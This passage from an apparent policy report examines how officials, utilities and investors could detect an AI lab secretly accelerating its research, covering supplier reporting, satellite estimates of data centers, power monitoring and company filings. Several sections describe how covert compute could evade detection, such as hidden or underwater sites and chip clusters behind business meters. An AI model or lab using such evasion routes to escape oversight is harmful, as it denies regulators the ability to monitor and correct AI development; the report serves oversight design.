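Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips subject to export controls. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or the wrong user. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about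 1,000 kilometres of the server.

This would help to catch smugglers, but an accelerating lab would pass every check. Its chips would be in the data center where the supplier installed them, and their replies would be the same whether they were serving customers or testing research ideas. Regular checks could at least help officials count the working chips at each site, if the law also covered chips that stayed in the US.

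### Making suppliers report their largest users

A more direct approach would be to require suppliers to report any customer that uses more than a set amount of compute. The 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer scheme and later work by Heim and colleagues both suggested versions of this.

Banks, the model for both proposals, report suspicious transactions as well as cash payments above a fixed amount. For compute, a fixed threshold would work better. A supplier told to report suspicious demand would still have to judge what the demand meant, and would have a strong incentive to decide that it meant nothing. In the invented example, requiring suppliers to report suspicions might raise the probability of the last step from 20% to 90%, but the overall chance of a warning would still be only about 11% per supplier. If suppliers had to send in the figures every month, none of the four steps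 would depend on their judgment.

A legal duty to report would also address most of suppliers' reasons for staying silent. Commercial contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so the supplier would not be in breach. If every supplier had to report, a lab could not punish one by moving to another. The agency receiving the reports could add them up, so it would not mistake a transfer of work between providers for growth.

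The main privacy objection is that cloud customers have good reasons for secrecy. A drug company or a trading firm does not want officials to know how its work is going, and a government that gets one kind of record may later ask for more. The seriousness of this objection depends on the reporting threshold. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of about 12 to 17 million H100 chips working on AI at the end of 2025. A duty that began at 100,000 H100 equivalents would have covered at most about 170 customers, and in practice far fewer, because most compute users are much smaller. All five of the labs that Epoch AI tracks would have been well above that threshold.

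Billing records would be enough to show how much computing power each customer rented. To detect a customer shifting that power between training and inference, suppliers would also have to report how much went to each. This is more intrusive, although it need not involve reading any code or data.

The competition objection is harder to answer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the labs they supply, and a legal duty to study a client's workload would give them an excuse to learn more about a rival. Anthropic already tells investors that its partners' multiple roles create conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". If the providers also shared their records with each other, they could learn how much business each one had and use that information to set prices.

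Officials could reduce these risks by having each provider report only to the government, and by barring the staff who prepare the reports from sharing anything with the provider's own AI teams. Or the lab could report its own use, with the providers confirming only the totals. This would keep the details from rivals, but officials would have to trust the lab about how it divided its compute. The figures would also be valuable to stock traders now that Anthropic is a public company, so a leak from the agency could do real damage.

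A rule that applied only to cloud providers would also treat labs unequally. It would cover Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, but not Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns the machines. Labs would have another reason to build their own data centers, and the reports would gradually become less useful. To avoid this, the duty to report would have to cover anyone who operates a very large number of AI chips, including companies that use the chips themselves.

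The privacy and competition objections are strong arguments against letting cloud providers investigate their clients freely, but much weaker arguments against requiring suppliers to report monthly totals for a few dozen very large users. This rule would cost little because suppliers already collect most of the data. Officials could see a sudden purchase within weeks, without relying on a supplier to volunteer the information and risk losing its best client. It would be harder to detect a lab reallocating computing power it already had, even if suppliers also reported the split between training and inference.

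## Reading power use and construction

Suppliers can keep a lab's contracts confidential, but commercial satellites photograph its data centers, and local governments publish many of the permits. An outsider can use the images and permits to estimate how much power a site could use and roughly how many chips it could hold, but would find it much harder to learn what the lab is using the chips for.

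### What an outsider can find

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure AI data centers. Three features together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Air permits also help. Diesel generators usually need one because they pollute, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity. That capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites.

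Requests for grid connections can reveal plans earlier, but they are weak evidence of what a company will build. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* cites a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI was receiving 150 megawatts for its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, and had requested another 150. For the second, Colossus 2, the utility was studying a supply of between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts. A year later, Colossus 2 was running without any utility power.

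These records also become public late. Utilities and the mayor knew about Colossus 1 before its announcement in June 2024, but several city council members told NPR (2024) that they found out that day or the night before.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It warns that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot.

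### From cooling units to chips

Colossus 2 is a useful example because SpaceX later published figures that we can check the estimate against. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an image from September 8, 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which use fans to carry heat away from the building. Epoch AI estimates a chiller's capacity from its number of fans, and judged that these could support 200 megawatts. The calculation below treats that as IT power, the power available to servers and other computing equipment.

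| Step | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers to IT power | About 1.65 megawatts per chiller | 200 megawatts |
| IT power to chips | 1.2 kilowatts per Nvidia GB200 chip, times 1.74 for the rest of the server and other computing equipment | 96,000 chips |
| Chips to H100-equivalents | 2.5 per chip | 240,000 |
| IT power to power for the whole site | Times 1.4, for cooling, lighting and losses | 280 megawatts |

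The first step is uncertain because how much heat a chiller removes depends on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI finds that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts, or 68,000 to 134,000 chips.

The second step depends on knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner had bought about three months earlier. An outsider who wrongly assumed that Colossus 2 held H100s, which need about 1.45 kilowatts each with the same kind of overhead, would overestimate the number of chips at 138,000. They would also underestimate the computing power at 138,000 H100-equivalents instead of 240,000, an error of more than 40%. The last step adds less error. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 1.4 for companies like Google and Amazon, which would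 make the site's total 240 megawatts.

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing put the first cluster at about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as covering only the servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts. The estimate from the image was therefore 16% too low for power and 13% too low for chips. This is a good result, but Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model to fit sites where it had other evidence, so it may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites.

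Some errors are much larger. When Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Comparing several sources helps when they are available. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

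Changes at one site are easier to measure than its absolute size. If the model underestimates each chiller's capacity, it does so in every image, so twice as many identical chillers still means roughly twice the cooling. In January 2026, images were good enough to show that Colossus 2 fell short of the gigawatt Musk had claimed. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimates that IT power there reached 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June.

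### Comparing Huawei's site with SpaceX's

The same method works in countries where companies publish less, but with wider margins of error. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

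Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* looks for signs that each building was running. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in a satellite image, and one picture seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings were operating. The report also reduces the capacity to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts in use.

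Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's chip sales that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7% of its computing power, or between 3% and 13% if the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

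However, Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, so comparing the sites by electricity alone would overstate Huawei's position by a factor of two and a half. National totals are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts.

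### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI did not want to wait for the grid, so it brought in gas turbines. At Colossus 1 it applied for permits for 15 of them in January 2025. An outsider with only the application would have estimated about 250 megawatts, at 16.5 megawatts per turbine. Aerial photographs published that spring by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* put their capacity at 422 megawatts.

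Thermal cameras can also show whether a turbine is hot. Gas Outlook reports that the group's images showed 33 of the 35 turbines emitting heat, which suggests they were running. The count depends on having enough images and someone who can read them. Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators*, could find only eight bright spots in the one image it examined.

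xAI put its turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. For Floodlight's early 2026 investigation, *'A different set of rules'*, a reporter flew a thermal drone over the plant and found 15 of 27 turbines running. Gillies explains in *Inside the reporting* that the newsroom had three experts check the images and obtained emails between xAI's consultants and the state. Cleanview puts the total capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 megawatts. If the 15 running turbines were of average size, they could produce about 275 megawatts, which is plausible for a site that Epoch AI credited with 239 megawatts of IT power at the time.

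The official turbine count was soon out of date. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines. The state then confirmed 46, and by mid-May Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images.

The dispute is over whether the turbines needed permits. Mississippi's regulator exempted them for up to a year because they sit on trailers, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said in January 2026 that such machines need a permit. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, can go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the judge found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's air rules but has not ruled on whether the company broke the law.

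Because of the exemption, the turbines could run without a permit, so outsiders had none to read. The lawsuit also shows how a court might get leverage over a lab. xAI said its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, so an order to switch the turbines off could stop most of the work at Colossus 2. But the plaintiffs needed more than six months to get past the motion to dismiss, and a fast intelligence explosion could be over by then.

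### How long a new site takes

Very large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). More recently, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Horinger, buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

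Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Cleanview reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the regional grid that includes the state, so companies with enough money build their own power plants. Colossus 1 started up four months after its first mobile generators arrived. Colossus 2 had its first cluster less than eight months after land clearing began. xAI used an existing building for each.

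A data center that a lab started building in response to accelerating research would probably open too late to affect a five-month intelligence explosion. Images of new construction mostly reflect decisions that companies made a year or more ago. They are more useful for estimating how much compute a lab could have in the near future. If the sites a lab uses can grow by only half over the next year, the lab can't triple its compute without renting machines elsewhere, and satellite images wouldn't show who was renting them.

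### Whether a lab could hide a data center

Most research on finding data centers is about how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, including devices on the chips, equipment outside them, and people such as whistleblowers. Several other studies deal directly with secret sites, and in all of them a site's size makes a large difference to how easily it can be found.

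*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, few enough that a government could check most of them individually. It also notes that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state might power a secret site without using the grid.

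*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though no one could rule one out with full confidence. It also uses chip production to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million chips produced, outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, leaving around a million that could, in principle, be in one hidden cluster. If each chip were an H100, that would be nearly as many as Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

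A hidden site is easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the best chance of detecting an underwater data center comes from watching the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A running site would be much harder to detect, although maintenance visits might reveal it. According to the study, mines and other excavations would be much easier for an evader to maintain.

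An evader could also split a training run among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers groups of only 16 H100s. Each group needs about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and draws that power day and night. Few businesses use power so steadily. Among measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A group of chips with its own electricity meter would therefore be easy to spot.

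The evader could instead hide each group behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that the US has about 235,000 suitable hosts, and that a covert run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 of them over two years. If inspectors visit n of the N possible hosts at random and k of them hide chips, then:

chance of missing them all ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

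With N at 235,000 and k at 131, inspectors need about 5,300 visits over two years to bring this chance down to 5%. That is roughly 2,650 a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety agency makes. At that rate, the chance of finding the network within six months is about 52%. A smaller run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 hosts, and finding one over two years would take about 24,000 visits a year. These figures all assume that an inspector always recognises the chips.

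British Columbia's electricity utility has dealt with a similar problem. In the early 2010s thousands of illegal cannabis growers were stealing power, each using about as much as one of Parshall's groups. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by looking for gaps between the power entering its lines and the total on its customers' meters.

The results are fairly encouraging for governments that want to enforce a ban, but they have little bearing on a lab that accelerates at a known site such as Colossus 2. Such a lab has no building to hide and breaks no agreement, and an inspector who counted every chip would get the same number before and after the acceleration.

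### What the building leaves out

A data center's capacity limits how much work it can do at one time, but Epoch AI reports that average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that went from 60% to 80% would use a third more power and could do up to about a third more computing, without adding equipment that would show in satellite images.

How heavily the chips are used is even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls utilization the most important factor in its calculation, and a contested one. It uses a range of 40–70% for chips that run models, so one site could get nearly twice as much computing as another from the same number of chips.

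Images don't show who is using the chips either. SpaceX owns those at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users too. Outsiders know from company disclosures that Anthropic began using the site in June 2026. The buildings would have looked the same if SpaceX had kept all the capacity. Images also wouldn't show a lab moving machines from customers to research at an existing site.

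Readings of power use over time could help distinguish training from serving customers. The chips in a large training run work in step, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customers' requests arrive at different moments, so their effects on power use largely average out. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the training rhythm even if its speed drifts. The detector was tested on simulated data because the researchers had no measurements from real data centers.

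The simulated sites each run one dominant job alongside smaller ones. A lab whose research was accelerating might instead run thousands of experiments at once, none large enough to determine the pattern of the whole site's power use. The detector could then miss a big increase in research.

Research agents are harder to pick out, just as they are for a cloud provider. Suppose a site draws 800 megawatts by day and 500 at night (the numbers are invented). If research agents filled the quiet hours, the site would draw 800 all the time. Constant draw would still be weak evidence of acceleration, because ordinary training or customers' own agents could also fill those hours.

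### Who has the meter readings

A utility has meter readings for any site it supplies. Parshall says that about 85% of commercial meters in the US are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour. Those readings are frequent enough to show a site becoming busier or using more power at night, but far too infrequent to show the repeating pattern of power use in a training run, which requires a meter that takes readings many times more often.

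Officials can sometimes get these records. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used unusual amounts of power, to help them find cannabis growers. Parshall notes that US businesses have less protection from searches than households do, and that officials can use administrative warrants. Officials would still need a reason to ask for a lab's records, and high electricity use at a data center would not be one.

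If a site has its own power plant, the utility may have no records of the site's power use. As of May 2026, all of Colossus 2's electricity came from the company's turbines, so the company had the best readings. A gas supplier would know how much fuel the turbines burned, which is a fair guide to how much power the site used in total but not to what it used the power for.

The US government already collects a lot of electricity data, mostly for other reasons. Utilities report annually to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, on Form EIA-861. Power plants report their generation on Form EIA-923, and Parshall expects the monthly figures to expose an industrial site that diverted its own power to hidden chips. The agency also surveys commercial buildings, but the data Parshall used for the national building stock date from 2018, before the current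 construction boom.

The annual reports combine many customers, and the categories are unreliable. One Texas retailer reported 315,197 industrial customers, while the companies that own the state's power lines counted 24,776 in the whole state. An official trying to follow one lab would need hourly readings from each of its sites and the output of any turbines. The readings would show only whether the lab was using more power, so the official would still have to ask the lab what the power was for.

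## Reading investors' information and company filings

A lab can ignore an official who has no legal right to an answer, but it has to tell investors and lenders more because it wants their money. They ask how the lab will spend it, and a company that sells shares to the public has to publish regular accounts.

### What private investors and lenders learn

Venture funds and strategic investors (companies that invest partly to help their own business) usually negotiate information rights. A large shareholder typically gets quarterly accounts and the annual budget, and promises to keep them confidential. If the budget listed compute for customers and compute for research separately, investors could see a planned reallocation before it happened. They might also hear about research progress in meetings, but the lab decides how much to tell them.

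Anthropic's forecasts show how good this kind of information can be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. In late October, Anthropic published the actual figures, which were $11.6 billion and $974 million. The revenue forecast was about 6% too low and the profit forecast about 43% too low. Both forecasts reached the press months before the accounts came out, but neither included any information about research.

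Lenders mostly want to know whether the borrower will pay. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes reports in June 2026 of a lease arrangement that would be financed by about $35.5 billion of notes and stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom would cover some of the loss on the safer notes if the equipment were worth less than expected. Lenders considering the notes would study the lease, Broadcom's guarantee and the resale value of the chips. They would have little reason to ask what the chips were computing, because that wouldn't change the rent.

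Some of this information becomes public through other companies' reports. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's quarterly report mentions a credit facility for Anthropic that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Investment funds also publish the value of their private holdings each quarter, and one had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic. A sudden rise in the fund's valuation of Anthropic could mean investors had heard of a breakthrough, but it could also reflect good sales or higher prices for AI companies in general.

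### What a listed company has to disclose

Under long-standing US rules, a listed company must publish accounts within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, and its annual report within 60 to 90 days of the end of the year. It must also report certain events within four business days. These include bankruptcy and the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, but not a research breakthrough. Renting compute is ordinary business for a lab, so a lab might not have to report a new contract that quickly unless it depended heavily on the contract.

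The company has to report the total cost of research and development in its accounts, but not what the research found. It also has to describe its material risks and any known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results. If managers expected self-improving models to change revenue or costs, that could count as a known trend.

US law does not require companies to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The law is stricter about a prospectus, the document a company uses to offer its shares, because buyers can also sue if it omits facts that the regulations require. Regulators do not vouch for a prospectus's contents, and the cover of Anthropic's includes the standard statement that none of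 them has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

A company's first public figures can be months old. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The public version followed on October 26, with accounts only up to June 30. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. Mowshowitz notes that some people accused the company of hiding its latest results. He thinks it hadn't had time to prepare them to the required standard, since the quarter had ended only 26 days before the public filing. Journalists had already reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, within 1% of the true figure.

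A filing reveals much more than outsiders can piece together from other sources. After the confidential submission, the investment firm inter.capital counted three disclosed compute agreements worth about $145 billion. Anthropic's own total in November was $895.4 billion, partly because it had signed more contracts in between.

### Anthropic's third quarter

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the amended filing. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. The operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges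 for matching employees' donations.

Almost all of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is for compute and infrastructure, spread over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A Chinese summary of the prospectus, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later.

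Someone looking for signs of an acceleration could find them in all of these figures, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Figure | How faster research could explain it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion of short-term compute | Researchers needed running machines at once | Customers' use grew faster than planned |
| Revenue growth down from 144% to 47% | The lab moved compute from customers to research | Rivals released better models, and few companies can keep more than doubling every quarter |
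| $895.4 billion of commitments | The lab expects research to need far more compute | The lab expects many more customers, and long contracts are cheaper |
| Revenue per employee up almost fivefold | Models do work that staff used to do | Sales grew faster than the company could hire |

The short-term compute deserves the closest look, because a lab in a hurry would probably rent machines that were already running. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost 80%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Customers' use did not grow that fast. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the quarters, so revenue would have grown about 52% at constant prices.

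The remaining increase might come from research or from the higher price of short-term compute. Suppose short-term compute costs 40% more than compute under long contracts. At the long-contract price, Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have been about $3.6 billion, and the whole bill about $8.5 billion. That is a little over 50% more than in the second quarter, almost the same as the growth in customers' use. If the premium was smaller, the lab probably bought more compute than the growth in customers' use explains. Anthropic didn't publish the premium, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The calculation also assumes that none of the second quarter's compute was short-term.

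The operating loss is a poor clue because it includes the donation charge, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less useful, because most of it was an accounting charge that grew as the company's convertible notes gained value.

According to Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave an ordinary reason for the company's shortage of compute earlier in the year, saying that rapid growth had greatly increased its need for computing power. He would have had little reason to mention research even if it had been part of the cause, but the revenue figures support his explanation. Mowshowitz also gives an ordinary reason for the slower growth in the third quarter, which is that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's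 Astra.

### Finding research in the accounts

A lab's accounts can show how it splits its spending on compute between customers and research, which chip orders and satellite images can't. Accountants normally treat compute that serves customers as part of the cost of revenue, and compute that researchers use as research and development. If a lab moved machines from customers to research, its total bill would stay the same but the split would change.

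Anthropic's figures already show a large increase in spending on research compute. Research took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about three quarters or more in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures. If Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute in that half-year, $7.3 billion went to research, 3.6 times the average rate in 2025.

Ordinary growth explains most of this, but perhaps not all. According to Epoch AI's Josh You, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would be 2.8 times as high after the nine months between the middle of 2025 and the middle of the 2026 period. Total compute spending did grow by about that much, but research spending grew faster, which suggests that research was taking a larger share of Anthropic's compute.

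This is real evidence of a shift toward research, but weak evidence that research was accelerating. The cost of serving customers had fallen sharply relative to revenue, which would have reduced its share of the bill even if managers had no plan to favour research. The 2025 estimate also comes from leaked projections, which may use different categories from the company's filing. Later quarters will be easier to compare with each other if Anthropic keeps reporting the split the same way.

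Even a perfect split would show only the cost of research compute. If a lab's models suddenly made its researchers ten times as productive on the same machines, the lab would report the same expense as before.

### OpenAI and the labs inside larger companies

OpenAI submitted its own confidential filing on June 8 (PitchBook, 2026), but *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) says OpenAI's listing is now expected next year. Outsiders therefore know about as much about OpenAI as they did about Anthropic before October. PitchBook complained then that it could not see Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how much compute is left for research.

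OpenAI's total compute spending is better known. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. By You's estimate, its compute spending is growing threefold a year. Outsiders could notice a sharp rise above that rate if someone leaked or announced the new total. But OpenAI could double its research compute without changing the total by reassigning machines that serve customers.

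Google and Meta have published audited accounts for years, but their labs are harder to follow than Anthropic because the accounts combine the labs' research with work on many other products. If Google moved chips from advertising research to DeepMind, the group's total spending on research and on chips could stay the same. This is one reason Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute has such a wide range.

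SpaceX's profits are hard to interpret because the company both contains an AI lab and rents machines to Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, reports that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company. An investor might take this as a sign that the lab was doing well, but some of the improvement probably came from rent paid by Anthropic, a competitor.

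### What an acceleration might cost

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost $70 million to $2 trillion, a range the author gets by "holding training costs fixed and naively extrapolating". The top is almost 30,000 times the bottom, so the range excludes very little. The author takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case because it lies near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The exact midpoint is about $12 billion, close to the lower end of the main case. The choice is convenient for discussion but has no other evidence behind it.

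These sums looked larger in 2025 than they do now. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 billion on compute in about three months and $100 billion in two and a half years. An explosion at the low end of the main case would fit within a normal quarterly budget, and investors would not need to approve anything.

The author suggests that a lab could pay for a more expensive intelligence explosion by selling weaker models or limited access to better ones, or by competing directly with firms in fields where expert labor is very profitable. The author also considers a government-funded project, but expects that officials would then demand to know something about the work.

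A lab could probably support itself for months by selling weaker models, but it is doubtful that it could do so for several years. Anthropic still grew 47% in a quarter when, by Mowshowitz's account, customers were unhappy with several of its models. If it withheld its best model while rivals released theirs, many customers could leave, since most of its revenue depends on how much they choose to use its models. Selling limited access to trading firms might bring in a lot of money per customer, but it would have to replace part of the revenue of a business that brings in $17 billion a quarter.

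To show how much private investors will pay for one large project, the post lists the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion. A single Anthropic funding round has since raised more than either project cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts that round, in late May 2026, at $65 billion.

### When a lab could stop raising money

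Tully reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. By this measure, Anthropic already supports itself, but it could spend so little because its suppliers and their lenders had paid for most of the machines. Anthropic now plans to buy some of the chips itself, which will require far more capital.

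Anthropic may have had enough money to finance a short acceleration. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available on September 30, more than the highest figure in the post's main case. That excludes proceeds from its stock market listing, which Tully expected to raise another $100 billion. Operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, or $15.5 billion without the donation charge. At that rate, the company could have covered these expenses for more than two years with no revenue. The $146.6 billion includes a credit line that lenders might be able to withhold, but Tully puts cash and short-term investments alone at $122 billion, enough for nearly two years.

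Anthropic's compute bill will rise as the new contracts start. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $27 billion a quarter. If compute cost that much from the start and other expenses stayed the same, the $146.6 billion would last just over a year without revenue, more than twice as long as a five-month intelligence explosion. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its main compute contracts by value, so it would have to keep paying for them but would also keep the machines.

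Investors would have little power to stop such a project. They could refuse to buy new shares, but that would make no difference until the money ran out. They couldn't outvote the founders either, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

A lab that wants to keep expanding for years needs outside money for longer. Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 average about $108 billion a year. If compute took the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, the company would need about $185 billion a year in revenue. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. That figure would reach $185 billion in less than nine months at the third quarter's growth rate, or in a little over two years at 10% a quarter.

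An acceleration could shorten that time if the lab sold what it developed, or lengthen it if the lab turned customers away. A lab that expected to finish within a year might not care whether the time got shorter or longer.

### Whether a lab would announce it

A lab that needs money has a good reason to tell people that its research is speeding up. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* counts fundraising among the main reasons labs have worked so publicly, since investors care about users and revenue, and a secret product has neither. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has used even its compute as a selling point. By this argument, a lab that ran short of compute would have to raise money to buy more, and would announce its progress to get a better price from investors.

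Spending alone has not always impressed investors. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen after its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. An accelerating lab would therefore want to show investors results, not just higher spending. It could do so privately, under a confidentiality agreement, so the public might not learn of them.

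Anthropic gave a public warning while preparing to sell shares. Rijo found that the November amendment contained language, absent from the version a week earlier, about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. According to the amendment, Anthropic's internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

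A skeptic could discount the warning, because companies describe remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the filing also mentions "existential risk to humanity". This danger would also appeal to many investors, because a lab that can speed up its own research might pull ahead of its competitors.

Still, the warning is better evidence than any of the figures in the accounts. It refers to the company's internal estimates, and buyers of the shares could sue if Anthropic had invented them. It is also consistent with the figures Anthropic had already published on how much of its research and development its models were doing. The accounts would look much the same if Anthropic were only a popular company that had run short of machines.

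The warning came from a lab that was about to raise money from the public. A private lab with enough cash for the next year would not need to publish a prospectus, and its investors might be required to keep what they know confidential. A listed lab has to report material changes to its risks every quarter, so it has less freedom to stay silent than a private one.

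## Checking what government reporting rules would reveal

Securities law exists to protect investors, and it applies only to labs that sell shares to the public. Some governments also require labs to report on their most powerful models, whoever owns the company. Those reports go to officials, who might have the power to act on a warning.

To compare the rules, suppose an American lab doubles its pace of research in January 2027. It uses only the compute it already has, releases nothing and has no accidents. Its algorithms now become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times as efficient, as in Stix and colleagues' example, so by the end of June it has made what used to be a year's progress. It earns more than $500 million a year and has trained models with more than 10^26 operations, so it is large enough for every rule in the table.

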